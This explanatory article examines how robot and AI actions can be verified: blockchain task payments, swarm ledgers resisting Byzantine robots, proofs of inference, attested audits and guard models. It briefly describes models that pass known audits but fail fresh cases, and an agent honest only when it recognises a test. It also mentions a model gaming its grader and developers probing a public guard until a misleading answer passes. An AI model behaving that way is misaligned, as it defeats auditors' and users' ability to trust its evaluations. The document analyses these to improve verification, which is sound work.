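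Groshev and Castelló Ferrer (2026), in *RODEO*, built a complete system of this kind at IE University in Spain. Its rules for assigning and paying for work are smart contracts on Sepolia, a public Ethereum test network. The robot, a wheeled base with an arm, collected rubbish that students had left in a laboratory. Each job took six steps:

1. The organisation creates a task on a web page, and a contract locks up 100 tokens as payment.
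2. Another contract assigns the task to an available robot.
3. The robot picks up the item and takes it to a smart bin. The bin's camera and software identify the type of rubbish, and the bin sends a confirmation after the robot has dropped the item in the right place.
4. The robot submits a rosbag, a standard recording of the messages that pass between a robot's components. Only the task number and the file's location go to the contract.
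5. An oracle, here a Python program on a server in the laboratory, downloads the file and replays it in a robot simulator called Gazebo. It checks that the robot stopped in the right places, that the arm moved as expected, that the gripper opened at the bin, and that the recording contains the bin's confirmation.
6. The oracle posts its verdict, and the contract either pays the robot or refunds the organisation.

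When the robot's battery fell to 50%, the robot created a task of its own and paid the organisation 200 tokens to recharge it. The organisation then had to submit a log of the energy it had supplied.

The trials ran for three days, from September 10 to 12, 2025.

| | Collecting rubbish | Charging the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 51 | 8 |
| Typical time for the task | 3.2 minutes | 65.5 minutes |
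| Typical time to check the evidence | 1.1 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Payment | 100 tokens to the robot | 200 tokens from the robot |

The oracle spends nearly all of the time it needs to check a rubbish task replaying the recording at three times normal speed. At that speed, a 26-minute delivery would take almost nine minutes to check. That delay is acceptable for a payment, but the company would need about one server for every three robots that were constantly busy.

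The robot's balance rose from 2,000 tokens to 4,100, but 51 rewards minus eight charges should have left a gain of 3,500 tokens. Groshev and Castelló Ferrer do not explain the missing 1,400, though the transactions are public, so someone could trace them. They also state that the robot earned enough for 88 more hours of operation. This projection assumes 11 charges of eight hours each, but a gain of 2,100 tokens would buy only ten. The tokens have no value outside the experiment and the organisation set both prices, so the balance is weak evidence of whether such a robot could earn enough to cover its costs.

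In Groshev and Castelló Ferrer's paper, a robot, three contracts and an oracle handled 59 tasks from assignment to settlement. The paper does not report any attempts to cheat the system, and they acknowledge that false messages or an old recording could fool it.

### What RODEO still has to trust

The simulator gets its information from the file the robot submitted. If the robot sent yesterday's successful recording with today's task number, the replay would show the same stops, arm movements and confirmation from the bin. The oracle would need another way to detect that the recording was old.

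Groshev and Castelló Ferrer plan to have hardware sign or seal the recordings. This would make false messages harder to insert, but an old recording would still have a valid signature. To detect reuse, the contract could also issue a random number with each task, and the bin could include it in a signed confirmation. A recording from an earlier task would then contain the wrong number.

The bin's confirmation is the strongest evidence in the system because it comes from outside the robot. But it depends on the bin's camera and software, and the same laboratory developed the bin. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system also uses cameras around the room to track the exact positions of the robot, the charging dock and tagged pieces of rubbish, but a street has no comparable system.

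The contract acts on whatever verdict the oracle's server sends, so that verdict is final. In the experiment, the same laboratory owned the server and the robot and created the tasks. This is reasonable for a prototype, but a robot owner working for a stranger would not want payment to depend on the customer's own server.

A dispute months later could also be hard to settle, because whoever controls the storage could replace the recording after the verdict unless the file's location includes its hash. Adding the 32-byte hash to the transaction would reveal any replacement.

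### Who can confirm that the parcel arrived

Outside the laboratory, the robot company has four main sources of evidence for a delivery.

| Source | What it can support | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own log | The robot stopped at the address and opened its compartment | Faulty sensors; a false or replayed recording |
| An instrumented place, such as a parcel locker | A package with this barcode and weight went in at 14:31 | The locker's owner controls the record; most doorsteps have no such equipment |
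| An independent witness, such as a neighbour's camera | The robot was there and left a box | Nobody was watching; the camera can't see inside the box |
| The customer | She received the parcel and accepts it | She denies receiving it, or someone else uses her phone |

The robot's log is the easiest evidence to get because the robot produces it anyway, but it comes from the company, which wants to be paid. If the company and the customer both say the parcel arrived, that is much more convincing, since the customer has no obvious reason to pay for a parcel she never received. If they disagree, a smart contract can't determine which of them is lying.

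If payment depends on the customer's signature, she could take the parcel and refuse to sign. The company could keep the compartment locked until she signs, but then she has to sign before she can look inside. A compromise would be to ask for a signature that only confirms her presence, open the compartment, and release the payment an hour later unless she objects. Somebody would still have to judge objections, but most deliveries would not have any.

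The closest equivalent to RODEO's smart bin in a town is a parcel locker run by another company. The locker could weigh the package, scan its barcode and sign a receipt containing the task's random number. This would give the contract evidence from a party with nothing to gain from a false answer. However, the customer would have to walk to the locker, which removes much of the benefit of a delivery robot. Nearby robots could also act as witnesses, but only if enough of them are present and honest.

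### What OpenMind and peaq have built so far

Two companies want to provide this kind of evidence commercially. One is OpenMind, a San Francisco company that raised $20 million in August 2025, according to The Robot Report's *OpenMind raises $20M to connect intelligent machines* (2025). Its main products are OM1, open-source robot-control software that has been released in beta, and FABRIC, a network meant to give robots identities and let them coordinate and pay one another.

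OM1 turns camera images, speech and other inputs into short sentences, then merges these into a paragraph for one or more language models. OpenMind's chief executive told Fortune (2025) that the company logs these plain-language exchanges so that people can audit a robot's decisions. Such a log is tiny compared with 83 MB of video a second, and an insurer could read it without special tools. But if the software describes an empty doorstep as "parcel delivered", the log will contain the same error. The explanation a language model generates for a decision may also differ from what caused it, so investigators would still need the sensor data.

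Symbiotic (2025), a business partner of FABRIC that builds systems for deposits and penalties on blockchains, compared FABRIC's stage at the time to a security camera that records what a robot reports doing. The robots had cryptographic identities and could produce logs of their location, work and custody of goods, but users still had to trust that these reports were not falsified and that the sensors worked properly. Symbiotic listed protected hardware in the robot, cross-checks by nearby robots and sensors, and zero-knowledge proofs as later additions.

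Symbiotic overstates what these additions can do when it expects them to make bad behaviour "cryptographically impossible to hide or deny," because protected hardware and proofs don't correct a faulty sensor's readings. Cross-checks are more promising, but they need an independent robot close enough to observe the handover.

Symbiotic also gives a hypothetical example of a robot that fails to deliver a laptop. Nearby robots report the problem, someone analyses the log, and the manufacturer loses part of its deposit so that the customer can get a refund. The example skips the hardest part, which is deciding who is liable. Symbiotic says it might be the owner, manufacturer, operator or service provider, and a log of the robot's position can't show which.

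*패브릭 프로토콜(ROBO) 주요내용설명서(국문백서)* (2026), the cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb's partial Korean translation of the project's white paper, explains that operators must deposit a token called ROBO before their robots can offer services. Operators who declare more capacity must deposit more. Other token holders can add to the deposit and share the risk of penalties. The white paper reports a test with the payments company Circle in which robots could buy electricity at automatic charging stations with a digital dollar. It gives no measurements, and paying for electricity doesn't show that a robot has done any work.

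Most of the rest was still a plan in March 2026. The first quarter's goals were robot identities, payments for tasks and data collection. Rewards tied to verified work were due in the second quarter, support for several robots working together in the third, and better reliability in the fourth. The project intends to build its own blockchain after 2026.

Those rewards could give operators a new reason to cheat. The white paper sets aside 29.7% of all ROBO tokens for the project's community and links their release partly to "proof of robotic work". If the network pays for completed deliveries, an operator could order parcels from its own robot and confirm every one as the customer. The robot's report and the customer's confirmation would match because the operator would gain from the reward. Charging a fee larger than the reward would discourage this.

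The other company, peaq, runs a blockchain for machines and offers robot software called peaqOS. Since August 2026, robots running peaqOS have been able to use World ID, an identity system based on zero-knowledge proofs, to check whether they are dealing with a real person. The Next Web's *World ID and peaqOS bring privacy-preserving human verification to robots and machines* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a robot delivers medicine without receiving anyone's name. The patient verifies with World ID when placing the order, and the pharmacist does so before loading the robot. At the door, the robot unlocks its compartment only if the recipient proves that they are the person who placed the order.

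This check is better evidence than a pickup code, which someone could steal or pass on. It can also be too strict, because it would reject a neighbour collecting medicine for a patient who is ill in bed. The proof covers only the person collecting the medicine, so it would still be valid if the pharmacist had loaded the wrong medicine or the compartment were empty. The article describes the feature as available but reports no deliveries to real patients.

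## Robot groups that share a ledger

Another robot can confirm a delivery only if it is nearby. A swarm, which is a group of simple robots that share a task and have no central controller, has many potential witnesses. Since 2018, researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and their colleagues have studied swarms that keep a shared blockchain and use it to combine their measurements. The system has to cope with Byzantine robots, which are faulty or malicious and may send false information.

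### How the robots keep the ledger

The experiments with real robots use the Pi-puck, a small wheeled robot that carries a cheap computer with a 1 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory. Each robot is a node, so it stores its own copy of the ledger and runs the smart contract itself. It exchanges blocks only with robots within about 10 to 15 cm. The group therefore needs no internet connection, and an attacker cannot join from a distance.

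Pacheco, Strobel and colleagues (2024), in *Toychain*, describe a simple blockchain for this research. Each chain has a score, which grows with every block. When robot A meets robot B, they compare chains:

1. A asks B for the hash of its latest block and the score of its chain.
2. If the hashes differ and B's score is higher, A sends the hashes of its own last five blocks.
3. B looks for a block that both robots have and sends everything after it. If B finds none, A sends five older hashes.
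4. A checks that the new blocks follow the rules, then adopts them.

The robots also pass on transactions that are not yet in a block. A sensor estimate spreads this way until some robot puts it in a block. Every robot that receives the block then runs the contract on the estimate.

Proof of work would drain the batteries, so the robots use proof of authority, in which only robots on an approved list, called sealers, may add blocks. In most of the experiments, blocks are at least 15 seconds apart. The sealers take turns, but if one cannot be reached on its turn, another can add the block. A block made in turn adds 2 to the chain's score, and any other block adds 1. In a group with N sealers, a robot that has just added a block cannot add any of the next N/2 blocks, rounded down.

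### When the group splits and meets again

With eight sealers, each robot must wait four blocks after sealing one, so it takes five robots to keep the chain growing. If the group splits into five and three, the five can continue, but the three can add at most three more blocks. If it splits into four and four, both halves soon stop.

When the two parts meet again, the robots with the lower-scoring chain drop every block they have added since the split and adopt the other chain. The transactions from the dropped blocks return to the waiting list, so the robots' reports are not lost. But the contract now processes the transactions in a different order, and a result that the three robots have already acted on may disappear.

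Simionato, Strobel and colleagues give the example of a rescue in *Analysis and Mitigation of Inconsistencies in Blockchain-Enabled Robot Swarms*. If one chain contains a vote to save person A first and the other a vote to save person B first, the robots may split up, leaving too few in either place to carry anyone. Waiting for more blocks before acting reduces the risk. In simulations with 24 robots, waiting for six blocks took about two minutes and gave roughly an 80% chance of acting on consistent information. With eight robots, waiting for three blocks gave the same chance and took about 100 seconds.

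The researchers also had robots temporarily extend their communication range when their latest block was too old. This made inconsistencies less common in simulation, but a longer range also makes attacks from a distance easier. No design can remove inconsistencies entirely, because a group that keeps working while split cannot guarantee that all its members have the same record.

### Paying to report the colour of a floor

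In most of the Brussels experiments, robots wander across a floor of black and white tiles, check the colour beneath them once a second, and have to agree on the share of white tiles. The task stands in for more useful ones, such as measuring the average radiation in a contaminated area.

*Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) presented a smart contract that identifies and excludes Byzantine robots. A second simulation study by the same researchers, *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (2020), compared the approach with the usual method, in which each robot repeatedly averages its estimate with those of its neighbours. Under the usual method, a single robot that never changes its value eventually pulls all the others to that value. A stricter version discards the F highest and F lowest values, but it fails if there are more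 than F Byzantine robots or if one robot invents many identities (a Sybil attack).

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, moved to real robots and made them pay to report:

1. The contract gives every robot 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the payments become rarer.
2. A robot deposits 40 tokens with each estimate.
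3. Once the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it averages them. After the first round, it discards estimates too far from the current average before computing the new one.
4. Robots whose estimates count get their deposits back and share the deposits of the others.

If the contract accepts 13 of 16 estimates, for example, the three rejected robots lose 120 tokens in total, and each of the other 13 gains about 9.2. A robot whose estimates are always rejected soon has only the basic payments left and loses nearly all its influence. The chain can reach at most block 2,400 in ten hours, so the robot gets at most 12 payments, enough for six reports.

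Strobel and colleagues write that the contract accepts estimates within 20 percentage points of the average. However, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, describe the same method with a limit of 10 points, and only that limit fits the results. The true share of white tiles was 25%. If six of 24 robots reported 0%, the first average would be about 19%, so a contract with a 20-point limit would accept the false reports every time, whereas the contract in the experiments rejected them.

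In tests with 24 real robots, the median error was below 2.2 percentage points when up to nine (37.5%) were Byzantine and always reported 0%, and 0.6 points when none were. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error was below 3 points. Increasing the group from eight robots to 120 less than doubled the time to reach agreement.

The ledger used a modest share of the robots' processing power, memory and storage. In a one-hour run with eight real robots, the blockchain software used 26% of the processor's capacity on average and at most 16% of the memory. After ten simulated hours with 120 robots, the ledger took up 73.6 MB of a 16 GB card. These figures are low because each robot posts only a number rather than a recording.

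### Two ways to defeat the token rule

The 2023 experiments used a fixed group of robots. Zakir and colleagues tried the same method in an open swarm, which robots can join while it is working. When a new robot reporting 0% joined a healthy group every two minutes, the method still found the right answer, because the contract compared each newcomer's report with an average honest robots had already established.

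The contract failed when half of the initial eight robots were Byzantine, even though every robot that joined later was honest. If the four honest robots report 25% and the four Byzantine robots report 0%, the first average is 12.5%, which is more than 10 points from both reports. A few low readings from honest robots are enough to bring the average below 10%. The contract then accepts reports of 0% and rejects reports of 25%, so the Byzantine robots receive the honest robots' deposits. Honest newcomers lose their deposits in the same way.

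The published limit creates another weakness. Anyone can read a smart contract, so a "smart" Byzantine robot can always report 9 points below the current average and stay just inside the limit. If a share s of the reports come from such robots and honest ones always report 25%, the average settles at

25 − 9s/(1 − s)

If the smart robots send a third of the reports, they bring the average down to 20.5%. If their share exceeds 10/19, or about 53%, the average falls so low that the contract starts rejecting honest reports. The average then drops by another 9 points each round until it reaches zero.

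Strobel and colleagues foresaw such an attack and suggested that robots first commit to their estimates, then reveal them once the contract has enough commitments. This would stop a robot from copying the current round's reports, but the robot could still aim 9 points below the last published average.

### Letting members vote on removals

Zakir and colleagues instead let the robots decide which members to remove. They call the arrangement a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body whose members vote under rules written into a smart contract. A removal has three stages:

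1. About every eight minutes, each robot examines the others' recent estimates and can propose a vote. The contract opens one when half of the group, and at least five robots, have asked for it.
2. During the next five blocks, each eligible robot submits a list of suspects.
3. The contract removes any robot that is on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it.

The contract counts the votes but has no published limit for attackers to exploit. Each robot can use its own private test, but in the experiments all the honest robots used the same one. It checked first for three or more nearly identical estimates, as a sign of collusion, and then for outliers. The smart Byzantine robots still used the trick designed for the old 10-point limit, so the experiments don't show what would happen if attackers guessed the new test.

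Founding members can vote from the start, but newcomers must first contribute a certain number of valid estimates. Zakir and colleagues compared waiting periods of one and ten estimates, using both smart Byzantine robots and "naive" ones that always reported 0%.

The waiting period mattered most when Byzantine newcomers kept joining a group of twelve honest founders. Two arrived at each of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more replaced each robot the group removed. With the longer waiting period, Byzantine robots at one point made up as much as 80% of the group, but most could not vote yet. By the end, after 15 minutes without new arrivals, the founders had brought the Byzantine share below a third. With the shorter period, newcomers soon helped vote out the founders, and the Byzantine share reached 100%. Only founders can add blocks, so removing them can also stop the ledger and prevent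 further votes.

In another test, four of the twelve founders were Byzantine, and three newcomers replaced each removed robot, each with a 50% chance of being Byzantine. Smart robots were hard to detect, and about a third of the group remained Byzantine. The group's estimate still stayed within 5 points of the truth, because smart robots can avoid detection only if their false reports are fairly close to the truth.

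An attacker could report honestly ten times and then start voting against honest robots. Zakir and colleagues suggest that a DAO could guard against this by judging a robot by its whole history, but their test uses only recent estimates.

They also ran the takeover experiment with real robots, starting with eight in a one-square-metre arena and allowing up to 24. The group's size changed much as it had in simulation. But they ran each of the four combinations of waiting period and Byzantine type only once, so the trials show that the system can run on real hardware but don't show how often it would succeed.

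### Supplying facts to outside blockchains

A swarm can also act as an oracle for contracts unrelated to robots. *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a contract that pays landowners for preserving a forest, where payment depends on whether anyone has felled trees. Robots with different owners would inspect the forest, use their own ledger to agree on an answer, and post only the result to a public blockchain.

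In the experiments, twelve Pi-pucks had to report the colour of the one "valuable" landmark among three. A robot drove to a landmark, read its tag, and submitted the colour it saw, a deposit of tokens, and a vote on whether the landmark was valuable. The contract grouped similar colours together and decided when the deposits for a group reached two-thirds of the possible total.

The two-thirds rule is the best compromise between stalled decisions and false ones. If twelve robots have equal deposits, a decision takes eight reports. Four attackers cannot block it by staying silent, because the other eight robots are enough, and they cannot win it, because four is only half of eight. The four could block every decision if the rule required nine reports, and could win with four of the seven reports if it required seven.

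A robot's tokens determine how much its next vote counts. After each decision, the majority receives the minority's deposits, so attackers gradually lose influence. The majority also receives some newly created tokens, which reduce the relative weight of robots that did not take part.

Pacheco and colleagues ran 200 trials with real robots, including 160 trials with one to four attackers. Some attackers lied, some refused to vote, some did both, and some formed a wall in front of the valuable landmark to block the other robots. The group never agreed on a false answer. One or two attackers increased the decision time by less than 50%, but three or four slowed the group sharply.

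In 400 longer simulations with four attackers, the attackers took control five times and ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. When a third of the group is already hostile, one honest robot's mistake can be enough to let the attackers take control. These failures are consistent with the real trials, because only 40 of those had four attackers, and at the simulated failure rate of 1.25%, 40 trials would pass without a failure about 60% of the time. In the other simulations, the average time per decision fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 as the attackers lost tokens.

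### When the majority is wrong

All these systems assume that honest robots hold most of the votes or tokens. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker controls more than half of a fixed group, the ledger itself can no longer be trusted. The number of robots is also a poor measure of their independence. If one company owns seven of twelve delivery robots, it can decide every majority vote. Robots with different owners may still share a camera model or a software update, and a fault in either could make most of them wrong in the same way.

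Honest robots can also lose influence. In one of the 2023 simulations, two of the 18 honest robots sent poor estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the others for the rest of the ten-hour run. Zakir and colleagues' test for collusion may also flag honest robots, because their estimates become nearly identical as they approach the right answer. The robots that vote for a removal share the removed robot's tokens, so they gain even if that robot was honest.

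Each wrongful removal makes the next one more likely. A group of eight honest and four Byzantine robots has a safe majority, but if it removes five honest robots by mistake, the Byzantine robots outnumber the rest four to three. Pacheco and colleagues therefore never expel a robot from Swarm Oracle. A robot that has recovered from a fault can earn back its tokens, but one that is still faulty keeps a small vote.

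Honest robots without faults may disagree because they have seen different things. When Zakir and colleagues gathered the white tiles in two corners instead of scattering them, the estimates of twelve honest robots varied widely. On a delivery route, ten robots might report in the morning that Mill Street is open, and an eleventh might find it closed at 14:04. Under the 2023 rule, the eleventh robot would lose its deposit even though it alone had current information.

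Swarm Oracle's robots handle some of these disagreements by going to check another robot's report themselves before they vote on it. This would work for a street that stays closed all afternoon, but a parcel handover at 14:31 is over before a second robot can get there.

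## From correct execution to acceptable behaviour

Suppose the March model sends the robot along Mill Street just as a primary school lets out, and the robot knocks over a child. The log is intact, the camera image is genuine, and the company proves that the committed model produced this route from this image. The proof would be just as valid for a safe route, because it establishes only that y = M(x), where x is the image and y is the route, and not whether the route is acceptable. If an engineer had noticed the danger and replaced the route by hand, the proof would have failed.

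The same is true of a language model's mistakes and lies. If the company's complaints agent tells a customer she cannot have a refund when it could issue one, a proof that the model produced that answer is as valid as a proof that it produced an honest one.

A claim about acceptable behaviour also needs a standard. Let A(x, y) = 1 mean that output y is acceptable for input x. The company can test M on many inputs in advance, check each output against fixed rules, or have another model judge the outputs. Cryptography or secure hardware can show that the company did any of these as described, but not that A was the right standard. For proofs of inference, Lim and Yong similarly distinguish whether someone can prove a false statement about the encoded computation from whether the encoding captures the intended model. The second question is much harder to answer when the encoding has to capture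 what "acceptable" means.

### Proving a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a company could prove a model's test results without revealing its weights. The company proves the model's output for each test case, and every proof contains the same hash of the weights. It then publishes the proofs or combines them into a single proof of the overall score. If a customer later questions an answer, the company has to prove that weights with the same hash produced it.

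Proofs were very slow at the time. A proof for a language model with only 250,000 weights took 46 minutes, and each token needed a separate proof. South and colleagues therefore suggested giving customers the answer immediately and the proof later, or proving only the answers that someone challenged. Random challenges would make it risky for a provider to switch models, but each proof would cover only the challenged answer.

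Since then, the method has reached much larger models. The system from Liang and colleagues proves scores for models with up to 13 billion weights. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the difference in error rates between two groups of people or a score on prompts that the model should refuse, and sets the range of passing scores in advance.

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, still rated proofs of inference as needing research and development. None of the four vendors it examined sold them, and it considered the overhead far too high for commercial use. The overhead is less of a problem for a test that a company runs once. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proving 1,000 test cases of that length would cost about $64 and take 26 hours on one GPU.

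Secure hardware can also be used to certify a model's test score. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the auditor's test runs on the company's model inside a TEE, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The result goes into a public transparency log, and each later answer comes with an attestation that links it to the tested model and its score. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's summary is for a processor without the TEE. Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. In *PAL\*M* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues attested properties of language models on a protected processor and GPU with less than 11% overhead for common operations.

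### What 98% on 1,000 cases means

Suppose the company commits to its route model and to a test of 1,000 street situations. It proves that the model chose an acceptable route in 980 of them, and every later route comes with a proof that the same weights produced it.

This establishes only that the model's routes matched the test's labels in 980 cases, and proves nothing about other inputs. To estimate the model's error rate on other trips, the auditor has to pick the test cases at random from the trips the robots actually make. The true rate is then probably between 1.2% and 3.1% (95% confidence), or about 6 to 15 bad routes a day for a fleet that makes 500 trips daily. The proof attached to Tuesday's route does not show whether that route was bad.

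A high average score can also hide a weakness in one kind of situation. If 20 of 1,000 test cases involved a level crossing and the model failed only those, it would still score 98%. Rare dangers may not appear in the test at all. If one trip in 10,000 meets a flooded underpass, a random test of 1,000 trips has only about a 10% chance of including one.

The choice of test matters even more if the company knows the cases in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built models that scored over 99% on a known audit set and under 30% on fresh cases of the same kind. A proof that the deployed weights match the tested ones doesn't help, because the company does deploy the model that passed. Six of the nine earlier certification systems they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Most of their experiments used decision trees, a simpler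 kind of model, and their results for neural networks are preliminary.

The remedy is the order that Liang and colleagues use, with the commitment first and the test cases second. Luck and colleagues calculate how many randomly drawn cases this takes. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, n the number of cases and δ a margin. If the auditor passes any model with a measured error rate of at most t + δ, the chance of passing one whose true rate exceeds t + 2δ is at most

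2e^(−2nδ²)

With t = 2%, δ = 1 percentage point and 40,000 cases, a model that passes the test almost certainly has a true error rate of at most 4%. The chance of a mistake is below 0.1%. Doubling the margin δ reduces the number of cases to 10,000.

Judging thousands of routes by hand takes a lot of work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a way to shift most of it to the company. The auditor should tolerate deviations from the claimed score up to one threshold and reject those above a second, higher threshold. If the gap between the thresholds is g, she has to collect on the order of 1/g² cases but judge only about 1/g of them. For a gap of 2 percentage points, that is roughly 2,500 cases and 50 judgements, ignoring constant factors.

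The saving depends on both sides judging cases the same way. If they disagree by an average of κ per case, the usable gap shrinks to g − 2κ, so disagreement about 1% of the routes would eliminate the entire 2-point gap. Couteau and colleagues expect disagreement particularly when judging safety and ethics. For example, two people can easily agree that a street is closed but may disagree about whether a pavement is too crowded for a robot.

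A fresh test can also miss conditions that were absent when its cases were drawn, such as ice in July. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises a further problem for language models. Test results can single out one explanation of a model's behaviour only if no other explanation would produce the same results. A complaints agent that is always honest could give the same 1,000 answers as one that is honest only when it recognises a test.

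### When the weights stay the same but the system changes

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights and also on inputs such as the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. Suppose the company tests its complaints agent with instructions to explain customers' rights, then deploys it with instructions to discourage refunds. The hash of the weights is unchanged, so every same-weights proof still passes, but the 98% was measured under different instructions.

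| What changes after the test | Does a proof of the same weights still pass? | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | The proof itself |
| The system prompt or the randomness setting | Yes | A commitment to the full configuration, checked with each answer |
| A tool, such as the route planner's map service | Yes | A commitment to the tool's version, plus evidence of what it replied |
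| The streets, the weather or the customers | Yes | New tests |

The company should therefore commit to the prompt, settings and tools along with the weights, and each later proof should refer to all four, although a tool can still return different data at a later date.

The package should also include the number format. Schnabl and colleagues' method lets a company test a compressed version of its model and attest that it came from the original, but the attestation doesn't prove that the two behave alike. In their trial, a 4-bit version scored 51.4% on a knowledge test and a 16-bit version scored 58.9%, although differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap.

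### Checking every output against a rule

A rule can cover inputs that no test included, because the company applies it to each output. For example, the route model might have to avoid every street on the city's list of closures. The company could prove for each trip that the route avoids these streets, as an agent can prove that a refund is within its limit.

The city still has to keep the list accurate, and someone has to decide that avoiding those streets is enough. The route past the school would comply because Mill Street was open.

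*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a guard as sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive. For example, a guard that keeps a robot in its depot prevents traffic violations but also blocks permitted trips. The paper takes the set of forbidden outputs as given and leaves open how to specify it.

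Rules about language are hard to state exactly, so developers often use another model as the guard. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run an agent and a public guard program in a TEE, which signs a statement that the guard checked the response. In their tests, users could detect every change to the guard's code, the statement or the response. Responses took 25–38% longer, and signing added about a tenth of a second.

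The guard was much less reliable than the evidence that it had run. It caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. A harmful answer that got past it would still come with a valid statement. Because the guard is public, a dishonest developer can also keep testing misleading answers against it until one passes. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the method as proof of safety. They want researchers and developers to establish which guards are good enough, since most users won't examine the code.

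### Proving what a judge model decided

Many judgements, such as whether an apology to a customer was helpful, can't be made by applying a fixed rule. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score meant to reflect what people would prefer. Developers use these scores to train language models, and businesses can use them to rank answers or decide whom to pay.

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a committed reward model gave a particular score, for example in a marketplace that pays workers according to the scores of their answers. The evidence ties each score to the request, the weights, the number format and the version of the verifier, because an ordinary proof of inference can be valid but belong to another request. When the researchers replayed an old proof of this ordinary kind, or attached one to the wrong request, model or configuration,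 a generic verifier accepted it but theirs rejected it.

For models with 1 to 8 billion weights, producing the evidence took 50 to 206 seconds, and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds. A smart contract can record a short proof for about 217,000 gas, or 65 cents at the earlier illustrative prices, but that proof covers only some of the checks, and an auditor has to do the rest off-chain. The prototype uses the insecure curve BN254.

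The proof also doesn't cover the first step, in which software turns the text into lists of numbers, so it doesn't show that those numbers came from the text in the request. A dishonest provider could score a polished answer and report that score for a poor one, unless the customer or an auditor checks this step separately.

Even with that gap closed, the marketplace would have to trust the reward model's judgments. The reward models matched a benchmark's labels for the better of two answers 56–87% of the time, depending on the model and the length of the text, compared with 50% for guessing. The versions used in the proofs matched the labels 54.5–83% of the time. Liao and colleagues do not claim to prove that a reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

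Workers who are paid by score also have a reason to write whatever the judge scores highly. The small model trained by Chan and colleagues did this with its grading model, and a proof that the grading model ran correctly would have certified the inflated grades. The company could commission a verified test of the judge, but someone would have to choose and label the test cases.

### What the link to a tested model is worth

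Execution evidence is still useful because without it, customers cannot know whether the system they use is the one that was tested, however good the test was. It also protects honest companies from deploying the wrong version by mistake.

It also helps after something goes wrong. If an investigator finds that the March model fails at level crossings, the company can identify every trip the model planned and withdraw the model from every robot still running it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could show a court that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit. A user could also take a harmful answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

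In the school case, the records would establish which model chose the route and what the camera had shown it. The court could then concentrate on whether the company should have used that model near a school. The certified score might not help the company on that question. If the 20 failed test cases included crowded pavements, the ledger would show that the company had evidence of the problem before the accident.

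### Who reads the records, and when

As with an agent's refunds, evidence can prevent harm only if someone requires it before the action. Tests happen before deployment, and a guard that takes half a second can block a chat message before it is sent. But a proof that takes a minute or more comes too late to stop a robot that is about to enter a crowd. Liao and colleagues recommend their system for delayed audits and settlements. South and colleagues suggest answering first and proving later, which also provides the evidence too late to prevent harm.

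At the speeds Liao and colleagues measured, one computer could verify between 5,600 and 14,800 scores in eight hours. In the same time, a person who needs two minutes to judge whether an answer was acceptable could judge only 240 answers. The company therefore has to decide which records people should see, such as those of trips with a sudden stop or a complaint.

Someone needs to read a robot's logs promptly and have the authority to act on them. Suppose a robot nearly hits a child outside a school on Monday and knocks one over on Thursday. If the insurer opens the log only when the claim arrives, Monday's entry will help to establish liability. But the entry could have helped prevent the accident only if someone with the authority to take the robot off that street had read it before Thursday.
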